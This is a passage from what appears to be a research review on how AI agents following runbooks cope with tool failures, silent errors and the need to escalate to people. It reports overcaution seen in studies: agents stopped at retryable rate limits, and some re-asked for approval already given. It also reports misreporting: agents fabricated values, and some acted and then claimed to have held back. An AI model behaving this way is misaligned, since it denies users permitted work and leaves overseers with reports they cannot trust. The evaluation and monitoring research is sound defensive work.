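Newer models are much better at recovering from failures that they can detect and resolve. Sachin Gupta tested agents on a real installation of GitLab in November 2026. Each agent had to read some files, create one issue (an entry in GitLab's list of tasks and bugs), write a report and check the result, while the test injected errors such as rate limits and lost replies. Recovery was possible in 84 of Claude Opus 5.5's 96 runs, and it reached the right final state in all 84. GPT-6.1 Sol did the same, apart from one run whose outcome is unknown. The older GPT-4o mini reached the right final state in 72 runs under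 the same conditions.

The tasks were easy in other respects, because the instructions included the exact text of the issue and the report. The software around the agents also waited out rate limits and blocked duplicate changes. The result is good evidence that current models can complete a simple procedure despite brief failures when they have safeguards like these, but it doesn't show how they would perform without them.

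The study also found that advice about failures can make agents perform worse. In an experiment with older models, agents that tried to finish too early received either a neutral reminder or a list of unfinished steps. The list ended with the instruction "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete." GPT-4o mini succeeded in 142 of 216 runs with the reminder and 124 with the list. In all 20 cases where it succeeded with the reminder but not with the list, the obstacle was a rate limit of one or five seconds. With the list, the agent reported that it was blocked and stopped, although it could have tried again. In a separate experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol did worse with advice in 17 of 215 comparisons and better in none. All 17 involved bursts of server errors.

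The final instruction may not be the only cause, since the list differed from the reminder in other ways. Even so, runbook authors should be careful with lines such as "escalate if the query fails". An instruction to wait 30 seconds and try twice more before escalating gives an agent less discretion to give up early.

Newer models still struggle with requests that are on their way, though less than before. Liu and colleagues cite Li's results, in which GPT-5.6 Sol repeated such requests in 65% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 25%. In Liu and colleagues' own test, GPT-5.6 Sol reused the right key in all 40 trials of every version. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 39 of 40 trials when the test labelled a second, invalid key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it labelled that key "Candidate recovery key". A misleading label in a runbook or log could therefore undo the protection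 that keys provide.

### When is a fault test valid evidence?

A fault test can understate a fault's effect if the agent doesn't encounter the fault in every run. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) injected timeouts in 99% of trials, but a missing tool affected only 71%, because in the rest the agent never called that tool after the fault was in place. At that rate, a fault that lowers success by 40 points when it occurs would lower the average over all runs by only about 28 points.

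Leaving out the unaffected runs, as that study did, creates a different problem, because those runs may not be typical. In the MCP-Injector experiment, the fault never occurred in 55 of the 450 runs assigned one. Excluding those 55 increases the drop in task score from 60% to 67%. But in 29 of them the agent had called no tools, and a test should record that behaviour. Evaluators should therefore report results both for all runs and for those in which the fault occurred.

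A fault also has to affect the task to test recovery. One agent in the MCP-Injector experiment scored perfectly under faults because the altered data didn't change the calls it needed to make. *UndoBench* (2026) runs every task with and without the fault from the same starting point, which separates an agent's ability to recover from its ability to do the task. If the score is the same in both runs, the run records are needed to tell whether the agent recovered well or the fault was irrelevant.

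*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies stricter conditions. Its faults insert wrong data that looks normal into airline and retail tasks. Before a case was used, reviewers confirmed that the affected fact mattered to the task and that the agent could discover the error with its ordinary tools before relying on the wrong data. Each agent also had to solve the task without a fault first. The fault took effect in 1,189 of the 1,191 faulted runs.

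Even with these precautions, the same result can support different conclusions. In one kind of case, a booking system reported that it had changed a flight when it hadn't. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs, but in only 17 of those had the agent already seen that the booking was unchanged. In 57 the agent never looked at the booking again, and in 27 it saw the unchanged booking only after relying on the report. Adding a checking step to the runbook would address the 57 runs, but it would not necessarily help in the 17.

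The hardest condition to meet is that the faults resemble real ones, and *SSCBench* doesn't test whether its faults do. *AgentFaultBench* uses real GitLab error codes, but the study's author chose when they appeared and how long they lasted. Iannillo and colleagues took their mix of faults from real reports, but those reports over-represent lasting faults. A team's own logs are a better guide if they show how long each failure lasted and which systems failed at the same time.

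The choice of faults can greatly change an agent's score. For example, an agent might succeed in 98% of runs without faults, 95% with a brief fault and 30% during a lasting outage. If 3% of real incidents involve a brief fault and 0.5% a lasting outage, the agent will succeed in about 98% of incidents overall. The same agent would score about 36% in a test where every run has a fault, with 91.3% of the faults lasting and the rest brief. Evaluators should therefore publish a separate success rate for each kind of fault, so that a company can weight them by its own suppliers' failure rates.

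## What happens when an external system returns a plausible wrong answer?

A silent error is a wrong tool result that looks normal and has no error message. An outage gives an agent an error message or a missing reply to react to, but a silent error triggers no retry or alarm, and the agent uses the wrong result in later steps.

*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) sets three conditions for a silent failure: the call appears to succeed, the result is inadequate for the task, and neither the agent nor the user gets adequate notice of the problem. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) gives an example that is borderline, a reply with the status code for success and the text "Service under maintenance". An agent can catch this by reading the text carefully, but software that checks only the status code will miss it.

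*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a production agent system in which silent errors went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. People looking at the system's output found about 70% of them, and unit tests caught almost none.

### A stale reading in the availability guide

The last steps of Microsoft's availability guide compare a service's availability with that of its upstream service. Suppose a full disk lowers the service's availability while the upstream service is healthy. The agent finds no known exception or recent deployment, so it requests both services' availability figures. A caching fault makes the metrics system return upstream figures from a day last week when the upstream service had an outage. These invented readings show the effect on the correlation, r.

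| Readings | Availability (%) | r with this service today |
|---|---|---|
| This service, today | 99.9, 99.8, 96.0, 91.0, 90.0 | |
| Upstream, today | 99.9, 99.8, 99.9, 99.8, 99.9 | −0.01 |
| Upstream, last week | 99.9, 99.7, 95.0, 92.0, 91.0 | 0.99 |

The agent would call in an engineer if it had today's upstream figures, but it has last week's, so it transfers the ticket to the upstream team, which has nothing to fix. Every query succeeded, the calculation was correct and the agent followed the guide exactly.

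Conversely, if the upstream service is failing but the metrics system returns old, healthy figures, r will be low and the ticket will stay where it is. An out-of-date list of deployments at step 3.1 would make the agent skip the code checks.

Stale figures could be harder for the model to notice in Mao and colleagues' StepFly, where it sees only a few sample rows. But the program that loads the full figures could compare their timestamps with the incident's start time, which is more dependable than having the model check.

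### How easily silent errors arise

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent slightly wrong requests to 15 public research databases through their APIs, the interfaces programs use to query them. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which was up to 691 times too large. Six returned fewer records than requested, with no error, out of the 14 that could be tested for this. Three dropped a filter because its value contained a typo. Eleven of the 15 databases had at least one of these faults.

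The results show how a small defect in a written procedure can cause silent errors, but not how often such errors occur in practice, because the researchers chose the mistakes. On nine of these databases, agents with correct documentation answered 92.1% of counting questions correctly. When the researchers changed one filter name in the documentation, 3.5% of answers were correct and 89.8% were wrong counts. A runbook with an outdated filter name could cause the same errors.

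### Adoption and override rates

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how often agents pass wrong results on to the user. They gave 14 models three tools and altered what the tools returned.

The first tool was web search, which the models used to answer 418 factual questions. The researchers edited the search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. The second tool was a sub-agent, another language model that summarised documents on request. The researchers replaced a main claim in each of 45 summaries with a false one. The third was a code executor for 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided each number in its output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and in half of the problems they also reversed the sign.

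The study uses two measures:

adoption rate = runs whose final answer uses the wrong content / runs that received the wrong content

override rate = the adoption rate on items that the model answers correctly without the tool

A model counted as correct without the tool if it was right in at least two of three attempts. The table gives averages over the 14 models.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool (%) | Adoption rate (%) | Override rate (%) |
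|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Sub-agent | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code executor | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

Agents rejected many of the less plausible errors. When the search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, agents adopted it only 12.6% of the time. In arithmetic, they adopted 56.3% of wrong numbers that had the right sign but only 14.7% of those with the sign reversed. The most dangerous errors in a runbook are therefore probably wrong readings that fall within the normal range.

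Yang and colleagues also tested four stronger models on 90 of the search questions: Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models' adoption rates ranged from 48.9% to 59.3%, and their override rates from 33.3% to 40.0%. These figures are imprecise, with only one run per question, and all four models now have successors. But the results give little reason to think the problem is limited to weak models.

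Errors from several tools compound. In a further test, six models had to look up a literary fact, match it to a number in a table and use that number in a calculation. With correct tool results, average accuracy was 98.4% using search and 98.8% using the sub-agent. When both the lookup and the calculation returned wrong results, accuracy fell to 19.8% with search and 26.2% with the sub-agent. This is roughly what the separate adoption rates predict. Agents adopted 62.6% of the wrong search results and 52.7% of the wrong calculations, so if the two were independent, agents would avoid both errors in about 18% of runs (0.374 × 0.473).

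How a wrong result reaches a model can also affect whether the model accepts it. Six models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers from the code executor, but only 1.8% when the same numbers were in the user's message and the models had no tool. Evaluators who paste readings into a prompt could therefore greatly underestimate how often an agent will accept wrong readings from a tool. For search results and summaries, the rates were similar whether the wrong content came from a tool or the user's message.

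### Doubts that don't reach the user

Agents sometimes question a result in their reasoning and report it anyway. Yang and colleagues examined the written reasoning of two Qwen models in arithmetic runs that ended with the wrong number. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of these runs. Some of those mentions concerned only rounding or formatting, but the reasoning also included the correct value in 73% and 64% of the runs. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that used wrong search results or calculations included a warning to the user. Muse-Glimmer-30B gave most of the warnings, and without it the rate was 1.5%.

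Instructions helped a little. When agents were told to run a different kind of check whenever a result conflicted with what they knew, average adoption of wrong results fell from 75.4% to 70.0% for search, from 39.0% to 35.2% for the sub-agent and from 40.2% to 30.4% for the code executor. Accuracy barely fell when the tools were right. Telling agents instead to compare each result with prior knowledge reduced adoption further for search and the sub-agent, but made them reject more correct results.

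These modest gains may understate the value of checking. A second search also returned edited results, and a second calculation also returned a wrong number, so the agent could check the tool only against its own knowledge. A check in a runbook should use a different source, for example by comparing the upstream service's availability figures with the upstream team's list of open incidents.

### Partial results and fabrication

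*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* compares silent errors with failures that agents can see. Its 30 tasks use real files, databases and a local web server, and each has another route to the answer if a tool fails. Across 2,100 runs with planted faults, the paper counts a run as a fabrication if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if the agent gave no result or reported that the data was unavailable.

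| Model | Correct (%) | Honest failure (%) | Fabrication (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6 | 26.9 | 5.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9 | 18.1 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0 | 48.4 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9 | 55.2 | 25.9 |

"Fabrication" is a harsh word for some of these answers. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up correctly and reported total revenue of $32,000. The true figure was $48,750, so the answer would mislead a reader as badly as an invented figure would.

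Truncated data like this led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, the highest rate of any fault. When the system denied permission, the rate was 15.3%, and 78.1% of runs ended in honest failure. The figure for truncated data is probably too low, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for example when the result had only one row. If all the fabrications came from the other 223 runs, their rate would be about 56%.

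The researchers' explanation is "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts bad data the first time it sees it and builds an answer on it. The best evidence is an experiment that changed only the content of the faulty reply. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with a misleading partial result, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a message that the data was unavailable. Writing out their reasoning before acting appears to give agents some protection, since fabrication across all faults rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when they had to act without it.

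The study also tested a monitor that combined a second, stronger model with ordinary code. The model reviewed the agent's work once an error had appeared. The code rejected a final answer if none of its main values appeared in any tool output, or if a total didn't match a recalculation. The agent could then revise the rejected answer. With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

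On truncated data, however, the monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Most of those runs showed no error, so the second model was never triggered. The code check couldn't help much either, because a total calculated from half the rows matches the half that the tool returned. The wrong transfer in the availability guide would pass the same check.

### Silent errors in business workflows

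The closest evidence to runbooks comes from *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which replayed nine e-commerce workflows already in use, each up to a chosen step. An agent then took over and received the correct value from that step, a plausible wrong value or an obvious failure. *RITE* tested ten models this way at 167 points.

| What the agent received | Tasks completed, lowest to highest model (%) |
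|---|---|
| Correct value | 72–83 |
| Obvious failure | 51–56 |
| Plausible wrong value | 28–40 |

Every model did worse with a wrong value than with no value. In both cases the agent could get the correct value by repeating the original query, but it had to realise this was necessary. Depending on the model, agents noticed and acted on only 21–34% of the wrong values. When they noticed, they completed 66% of tasks if they queried the source again and 39% if they didn't.

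Some agents failed even after recovering the right value. One reconstructed the correct timestamps, then redefined the period it was supposed to examine and chose the wrong comment. Numbers matter most in monitoring data. Agents noticed 34% of shifted numbers, a higher share than for any other kind of error, but completed only 22% of the tasks that contained them.

Zhang and colleagues left out stale values because the agents had no timestamps or earlier readings to recognise them by. Monitoring data usually has timestamps, so a runbook test could include stale values.

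### Isn't it usually right to trust a tool?

Agents arguably behave sensibly when they trust a tool's result. People give them tools to provide information that the model lacks, and a test in which every result is wrong marks agents down for a habit that works well in ordinary use.

The argument is easy to make precise. Let a be the chance that the model is right unaided and s the chance that the tool is wrong. If their errors are independent and exactly one of them is right, the model should prefer its own answer only when

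a·s > (1 − a)(1 − s), which simplifies to s > 1 − a

A model should overrule a tool only if the tool is wrong more often than the model. The 14 models averaged 85.3% on arithmetic, so for a typical model, the code executor would have to be wrong more than 14.7% of the time. If the executor were wrong 1% of the time, the model would be right in only about 6% of their disagreements.

The override rate partly addresses this objection because it excludes questions that the model couldn't have answered, so a high rate means that tools are replacing correct answers with wrong ones. But unlike the evaluators, the agent doesn't know which answers are correct. An agent that always deferred to a reliable tool would have an override rate of 100% in this test and still be right nearly all the time in normal use.

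However, the objection doesn't excuse agents for adopting wrong sums in 13% of addition runs, since models can nearly always add two numbers. Even when an agent reasonably prefers the tool's answer, it should tell the user that its own calculation gave a different one.

Agents may also defer to a tool without considering whether it is reliable. In *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026), an agent used a prediction tool to sort research papers by subject, and its answers matched the tool's predictions 97.6–99.2% of the time. The tool could also provide a score meant to flag likely mistakes, but in 83% of cases the agent made a single call and never looked at the score. The model was small and old, and its instructions told it to consult the tool, so a current agent might be more careful.

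### Taking the decision away from the model

Software around the agent can catch some silent errors by testing whether results are consistent. Dip and colleagues use the rule that the number of records meeting a condition plus the number not meeting it must equal the total. Suppose a log contains 1,000 errors, 200 of them in the western region. If the log system ignores the region filter, it returns 1,000 for "west" and 1,000 for "not west". These add up to 2,000, so at least one count must be wrong.

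Researchers tested seven open-weight models on a catalogue that returned wrong counts, and compared three ways of acting on a failed check with having no check.

| Response to a failed check | Wrong counts reported (%) |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0 |
| Warn the agent | 70.1 |
| Warn the agent and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2 |
| Withhold the count | 1.7 |

The warning evidently affected the agents, because their stated confidence fell, but most still gave a number. Three GPT-5.6 models reported wrong counts in 59–89% of runs with no check and in at most 1.4% when the software withheld suspect counts.

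But withholding rarely led to the right answer. About 96% of the open-weight models' runs ended without a count, so someone would still have to find it. The rule also can't detect stale data, because if both counts and the total come from last week's copy of the log, they will still add up.

### What a runbook test should plant

A model may know who the chancellor is, but it can't know a service's availability ten minutes ago, so it has less reason to doubt a wrong reading. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this makes models more likely to adopt wrong answers. The adoption rate was 60% for facts that never change and 77% for those that change quickly. But operational data often comes with timestamps, units and related measurements that an agent can compare. The published adoption rates, which come from questions and arithmetic, are therefore good evidence of a weakness but poor estimates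 of how often an agent would misread monitoring data.

Evaluators could plant errors like these in runbook tests:

| Error | Example | Clue available to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stale reading | Upstream availability from last week | Timestamps before the incident |
| Wrong unit | A response time of 250 milliseconds reported as 0.25, with a limit of 200 | The unit in the tool's description |
| Partial result | Half the rows of a log query | A stated total larger than the number of rows |
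| Ignored filter | Errors from every region instead of one | The same count with and without the filter |

Each error in a test should change which next step the workflow calls for. One of Zhang and colleagues' errors changed an average viewing time from 64 to 77 seconds, or from 77 to 64. Both values were above the workflow's 60-second limit, so the result was the same. A repeated query should return the correct value in some runs, and in others it should return the same wrong value, so that the agent can find the error only by checking another source.

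The test also needs runs with correct data, because an agent can avoid silent errors by distrusting everything. When Dip and colleagues told the three GPT-5.6 models to do the consistency check themselves, wrong counts fell to between 2.5% and 6.9%, but average accuracy on tasks with no fault fell from 92% to 20%. On a real runbook, such an agent would rarely send an incident to the wrong team, but it would leave engineers most of the incidents it could have diagnosed.

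## Does an agent recognise when a step needs a person?

An agent that never hands an incident to an engineer will sometimes make decisions that belong to somebody else, but handing over every doubtful incident would save little work. StepFly's test provides little evidence about whether an agent can tell when to hand over, because the engineers who rewrote the guides may have already made many of the judgements. Other researchers have tested this ability more directly, mostly with tasks that an agent can't complete correctly without asking someone.

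### Four reasons to involve a person

Suppose a guide tells an agent to switch a failing orders database to its backup copy. The agent might need a person at this step for any of four reasons.

| Reason | Example | What the person provides |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The guide doesn't name the backup server | A fact |
| Vague condition | "Switch over if the delay is serious" | An interpretation |
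| Trade-off | Switching now ends the outage but loses the last two minutes of orders | A choice between two goods |
| Authority | Only a manager may approve a switch | Permission, and responsibility for the result |

Each reason needs a different remedy. The missing server name may be in a record that the agent can search. The guide's author can often fix a vague condition by adding a number, such as a delay of 30 seconds. More facts won't settle the trade-off, because two engineers who know everything about the incident could still disagree about whether lost orders are worse than a longer outage. An agent may be certain that switching is right but have no authority to do it.

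In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) treat lack of authority as a separate reason for an agent to pause, alongside missing inputs and facts it can't verify. They argue that an organisation's policy should determine which actions need approval, because a model may misjudge which actions are sensitive, or a user may persuade it that a risky action is routine.

Existing tests mostly cover missing information and vague conditions, and a few cover authority. They rarely cover trade-offs, perhaps because experts may disagree about the right choice. Even without agreement on the right choice, evaluators could test whether an agent recognises that a person should decide, by counting a run as successful if the agent sets out both options and waits for a decision.

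### HiL-Bench

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 150 software repairs and 150 database questions that agents could already handle, and removed or obscured some of the information in each. This created 1,131 gaps, with three to five in each task:

- **Missing information** (42%). A question asks about "quick pit stops" in motor racing without a time limit for "quick".
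- **Ambiguous requests** (36%). A question asks about countries in the Middle East, and people differ over which countries to include.
- **Contradictions** (22%). A request for figures on schools in northern California names schools in the south.

Agents could ask questions of a simulated person, played by another language model. If a question concerned one of the gaps, the simulated person gave the recorded answer. Otherwise it replied "irrelevant question". Each gap had to have a single correct answer, which rules out trade-offs.

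Most of the gaps appear only once the work has started. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Runbooks can have such gaps too. For example, an instruction to restart "the payments server" looks complete until a query returns two servers with that name.

To score the questions, the researchers combined two measures:

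precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which are relevant and resolve four of the gaps. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.08 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average of the two would be 44%, which is far too high for an agent that asks 46 irrelevant questions.

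The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model completed in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database, full information | Database, may ask | Ask-F1 | Software, full information | Software, may ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 22.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 32.1 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 44.5 | 84.7 | 5.3 | 41.1 |
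| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 57.5 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 29.9 |

These drops are very large, partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to complete a task. If Claude Opus 4.6 had an independent 61.2% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would succeed at least once 36% of the time, which is close to its actual 39.3%. A runbook with a single gap would probably cause a much smaller drop. However, an agent on call gets one attempt, not three.

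Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that models almost never completed without asking. This selection makes it clear that failures come from unresolved gaps, but it excludes gaps an agent could fill with a sensible guess.

An agent can have a low Ask-F1 and still complete its tasks. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models and the highest success rate, because irrelevant questions lower precision without stopping an agent from finishing. The measure also gives every question the same weight, whether it concerns a column heading or the deletion of customer records.

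The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models usually missed gaps and carried on with wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed them. In 45% of what the researchers classed as its alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Instructing an agent to watch for gaps would help little if it already notices them and doesn't ask about them.

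Training can improve this behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open-weight model, on 120 tasks. It earned 0.3 points for each question about a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and received a final reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. After training, it asked better questions, found more gaps and completed more of the work on 30 new tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa. The low scores in the table are therefore unlikely to be a lasting limit.

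### Newer models

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in October 2026, including some much newer than those above. The agents carried out 74 web tasks for simulated users, who described each task in their own words and often left requirements out. On tasks that only involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked at least one question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. None of the other seven models reached 5%.

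The questions were mostly unrelated to what the users had left out. GPT-6 Astra asked almost as often (21.1%) when it received the benchmark's original instruction, though this figure comes from only 38 runs. Of 609 questions from all nine models, 24% concerned a requirement the user had omitted, 53% concerned one the user had already stated, and the rest concerned no requirement.

On tasks that change something, such as sending an email or booking a stay, GPT-6 Astra asked the user in 53.5% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 49.3%. Much of the extra caution on these tasks came from following the user's instructions. Across the nine models, agents asked in 78% of runs where the user wanted to review the work first, and in 16% of those where the user told them to act. Writing "check with me before sending" in a runbook would probably work far better than relying on the agent to recognise that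 the step is sensitive.

### Declining to act

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested whether agents hold back when they should without doing so too often. They generated 263 pairs of tasks in simulated services. The agent should act in one task of each pair. The other task has a single change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that disagree, so the agent should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right.

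Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, got 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. Gemini acted correctly in 90.5% of the ordinary tasks and held back in 65.4% of the altered ones, while Claude acted correctly in 76.5% and held back in 79.0%. A company would want Gemini's profile for steps that are easy to undo and Claude's for steps that aren't, so it needs to see the two rates separately as well as the combined score.

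Averaged over all models, agents acted correctly in 80.6% of ordinary tasks and held back in 59.1% of altered ones. Being good at a task didn't make a model better at recognising when to leave it alone. For 15 of the 17 models, succeeding at the ordinary task went with a slightly lower chance of holding back on the altered version.

Agents did best when they lacked a necessary tool (67% of pairs) and worst when two sources of evidence conflicted (28%). In 74% of failures where the problem appeared during the work, the agent carried on after receiving a tool result that revealed it. Agents were no more likely to hold back when a task would change something than when it only required a report.

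In 115 runs, or 2.6% of the altered tasks, the agent acted first and then claimed to have held back. Several models cancelled a flight and only afterwards pointed out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. An agent following a runbook might similarly delete an old database and then report that the backup is incomplete. Evaluators therefore need to check the record of the agent's actions as well as its final message.

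The best evidence on authority comes from Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, who tested seven models in simulated personnel and software operations work. In 120 scenarios the agent lacked an input, a verified fact or permission, and in 54 of these it lacked permission. In another 24 it had everything it needed, including explicit approval. They compared agents with no special instruction, agents with a written instruction to pause, and agents whose software checked each tool call before running it.

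| Setup | Measure | GPT-4o (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | Unjustified actions stopped | 53.3 | 61.7 | 80.0 |
| | Approved actions completed | 79.2 | 29.2 | 45.8 |
| Written instruction | Unjustified actions stopped | 83.3 | 75.8 | 81.7 |
| | Approved actions completed | 4.2 | 8.3 | 62.5 |
| Software check | Unjustified actions stopped | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.8 |
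| | Approved actions completed | 91.7 | 79.2 | 91.7 |

GPT-4o completed 19 of the 24 approved actions without the written instruction and only one with it, because it kept asking for approval that the user had already given. The software check avoided this by having a separate model read the conversation and decide whether the user had approved the action.

The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 24 approved scenarios, but the approach suits runbooks well. A company can list the commands that need approval and have software block them until the right person approves. The agent then doesn't have to recognise the need for approval itself, except for commands the list misses. Trade-offs are harder to handle this way because they may arise in a step that is usually routine.

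### Vague instructions and missing ones

The incomplete computer tasks described earlier also provide evidence about when agents ask for clarification, although nobody answered their questions in that test. Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. If an agent asked for clarification, they replaced that run's result with the average result for the complete version of the same task.

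Answers would have raised the success rate by 6.6 points when the goal was ambiguous and by 24.1 points when it was missing. With answers, agents would have succeeded more often on tasks with a missing goal (36.6%) than on tasks with an ambiguous one (31.6%). Agents seem to ask when the goal is missing, but when the text is vague they tend to pick an interpretation and continue. If an engineer is there to answer, an obvious gap in a runbook may do less harm than a line such as "restart if necessary".

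Agents hardly ever asked about constraints. Every run failed when the constraints were missing, so the estimated gain of 3.2 points must come entirely from runs in which the agent asked. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of complete tasks, which suggests that they asked in only about 4% of the runs without constraints. These estimates are probably generous, because they assume that one answer restores everything the task was missing.

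### When to ask

An agent can ask a good question too late for the answer to help. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by supplying the missing information themselves at fixed points in a run. Each task lacked its goal, an input such as the right data source, a constraint or some background knowledge. The table shows how often agents succeeded at least once in three attempts, for the cases with the clearest results.

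| When the information arrived | Tool-use tasks, missing goal (%) | Tool-use tasks, missing input (%) | Software repairs, missing goal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 57 | 83 |
| After 10% of the work | 78 | 46 | 86 |
| After 30% | 50 | 36 | 81 |
| After 50% | 44 | 36 | 67 |
| After 70% | 39 | 32 | 81 |
| After 90% | 39 | 25 | 71 |
| Never | 40 | 33 | 46 |

On the tool-use tasks, learning the goal after 10% of the work added 38 points, but learning it after 30% added only 10. These tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so a wrong start uses up much of the run. On the software repairs, agents benefited greatly even from an answer that came near the end. An answer in the second half of a task was worse than none on only some of the tasks, although the study's summary gives this as a general warning. Each figure for a late answer is based on 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small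 differences could be due to chance.

A nine-step runbook is closer in length to the tool-use tasks, so an agent should settle the purpose of the work first, for example by asking which of two failing services to restore. But HiL-Bench shows that many gaps aren't visible until the agent reaches them. A fair test would measure how long the agent takes to ask once a gap becomes visible, and check whether it asks before taking any action that depends on the answer.

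Gulati and colleagues also recorded when agents asked questions unprompted in 300 runs on seven office tasks, 100 for each of three models. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its runs, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### The cost of asking

Interrupting an engineer costs something, so an agent shouldn't ask about every doubt. Let p be the chance that the agent's own choice is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of the interruption, including any delay. If the engineer always answers correctly, acting alone costs pL on average and asking costs c. The agent should ask when

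pL > c, or equivalently p > c/L

Suppose an interruption costs $50. If wrongly restarting a test server would cost $100, the agent should ask a person only when its chance of error is above 50%. If a mistake with the orders database would cost $50,000, it should ask when that chance is above 0.1%. A single confidence threshold for every step would therefore produce too many questions about test servers and too few about databases. The agents in Liu and colleagues' paired tasks showed no sign of adjusting for how much a mistake matters, since they held back about equally often whether or not a mistake would change anything.

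The rule depends on a good estimate of p, which an overconfident agent lacks. It also doesn't cover authority, because an agent may need approval even when p is zero. For a trade-off, it is unclear what "wrong" would mean.

The calculation changes when many agents share one engineer, because each question may delay the answers to others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this mathematically. Each agent lacks one fact, and in each period it can search the records for it, work on other parts of its task, or ask the engineer. The engineer is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

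In one of their examples, the engineer is always available and two agents are waiting. Agent A's task is more urgent than agent B's, but A has a 75% chance of finding its answer in the records, while B has only a 10% chance. The engineer should answer A first, at an expected total cost of 6.100, against 6.135 for answering B first. If agent C is also waiting, with the least urgent task and an answer that isn't in the records, the engineer should answer B first, at an expected total cost of 7.360 against 7.650, because A will probably find its own answer and leave the engineer free to help C.

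The order of A and B has changed even though nothing about either of them has. Wang and colleagues conclude that no priority score based on each task alone can always give the best order. An agent that knows only its own p, L and c can't tell how much its question will harm the others.

The delay can grow quickly. When only the engineer can supply the answers and the agents have nothing else to do, each pair of waiting questions adds an expected cost of

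min(wᵢ, wⱼ) / a

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the costs of delaying the two tasks for one period, and a is the chance that the engineer is available in any period. If every delay costs 1 and the engineer is available half the time, five waiting questions form ten pairs and add a cost of 20. Ten questions form 45 pairs and add 90. A large outage could raise dozens of questions at once, just when the engineer has least time for them.

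Agents should search harder for their own answers when the engineer is busy. But an agent with other useful work should sometimes ask sooner than an idle one, because it can work while it waits for the answer. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses an engineer's time.

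In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, a policy that accounted for these effects cost 18% less on average than one that always asked. It cost only 1.1% less than a policy in which each agent optimised its own decisions and ignored the others, but that saving rose to 12% with 48 tasks. A team with dozens of agents therefore needs a shared queue, though one with a handful can probably let each agent decide for itself.

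### When the person is absent, unsure or wrong

The simulated person in HiL-Bench can fill every planted gap and replies at once. A real on-call engineer may be asleep, new to the service or looking at the wrong dashboard. Wang and colleagues allow for an engineer who is away, but not for one who is mistaken.

If the engineer's answer is wrong with probability h and the agent follows it, asking costs c + hL on average. The agent should then ask only when

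(p − h)L > c

An agent with a 10% chance of error avoids that risk by asking an engineer who is always right. If the engineer is wrong 8% of the time, asking lowers the risk by only two percentage points.

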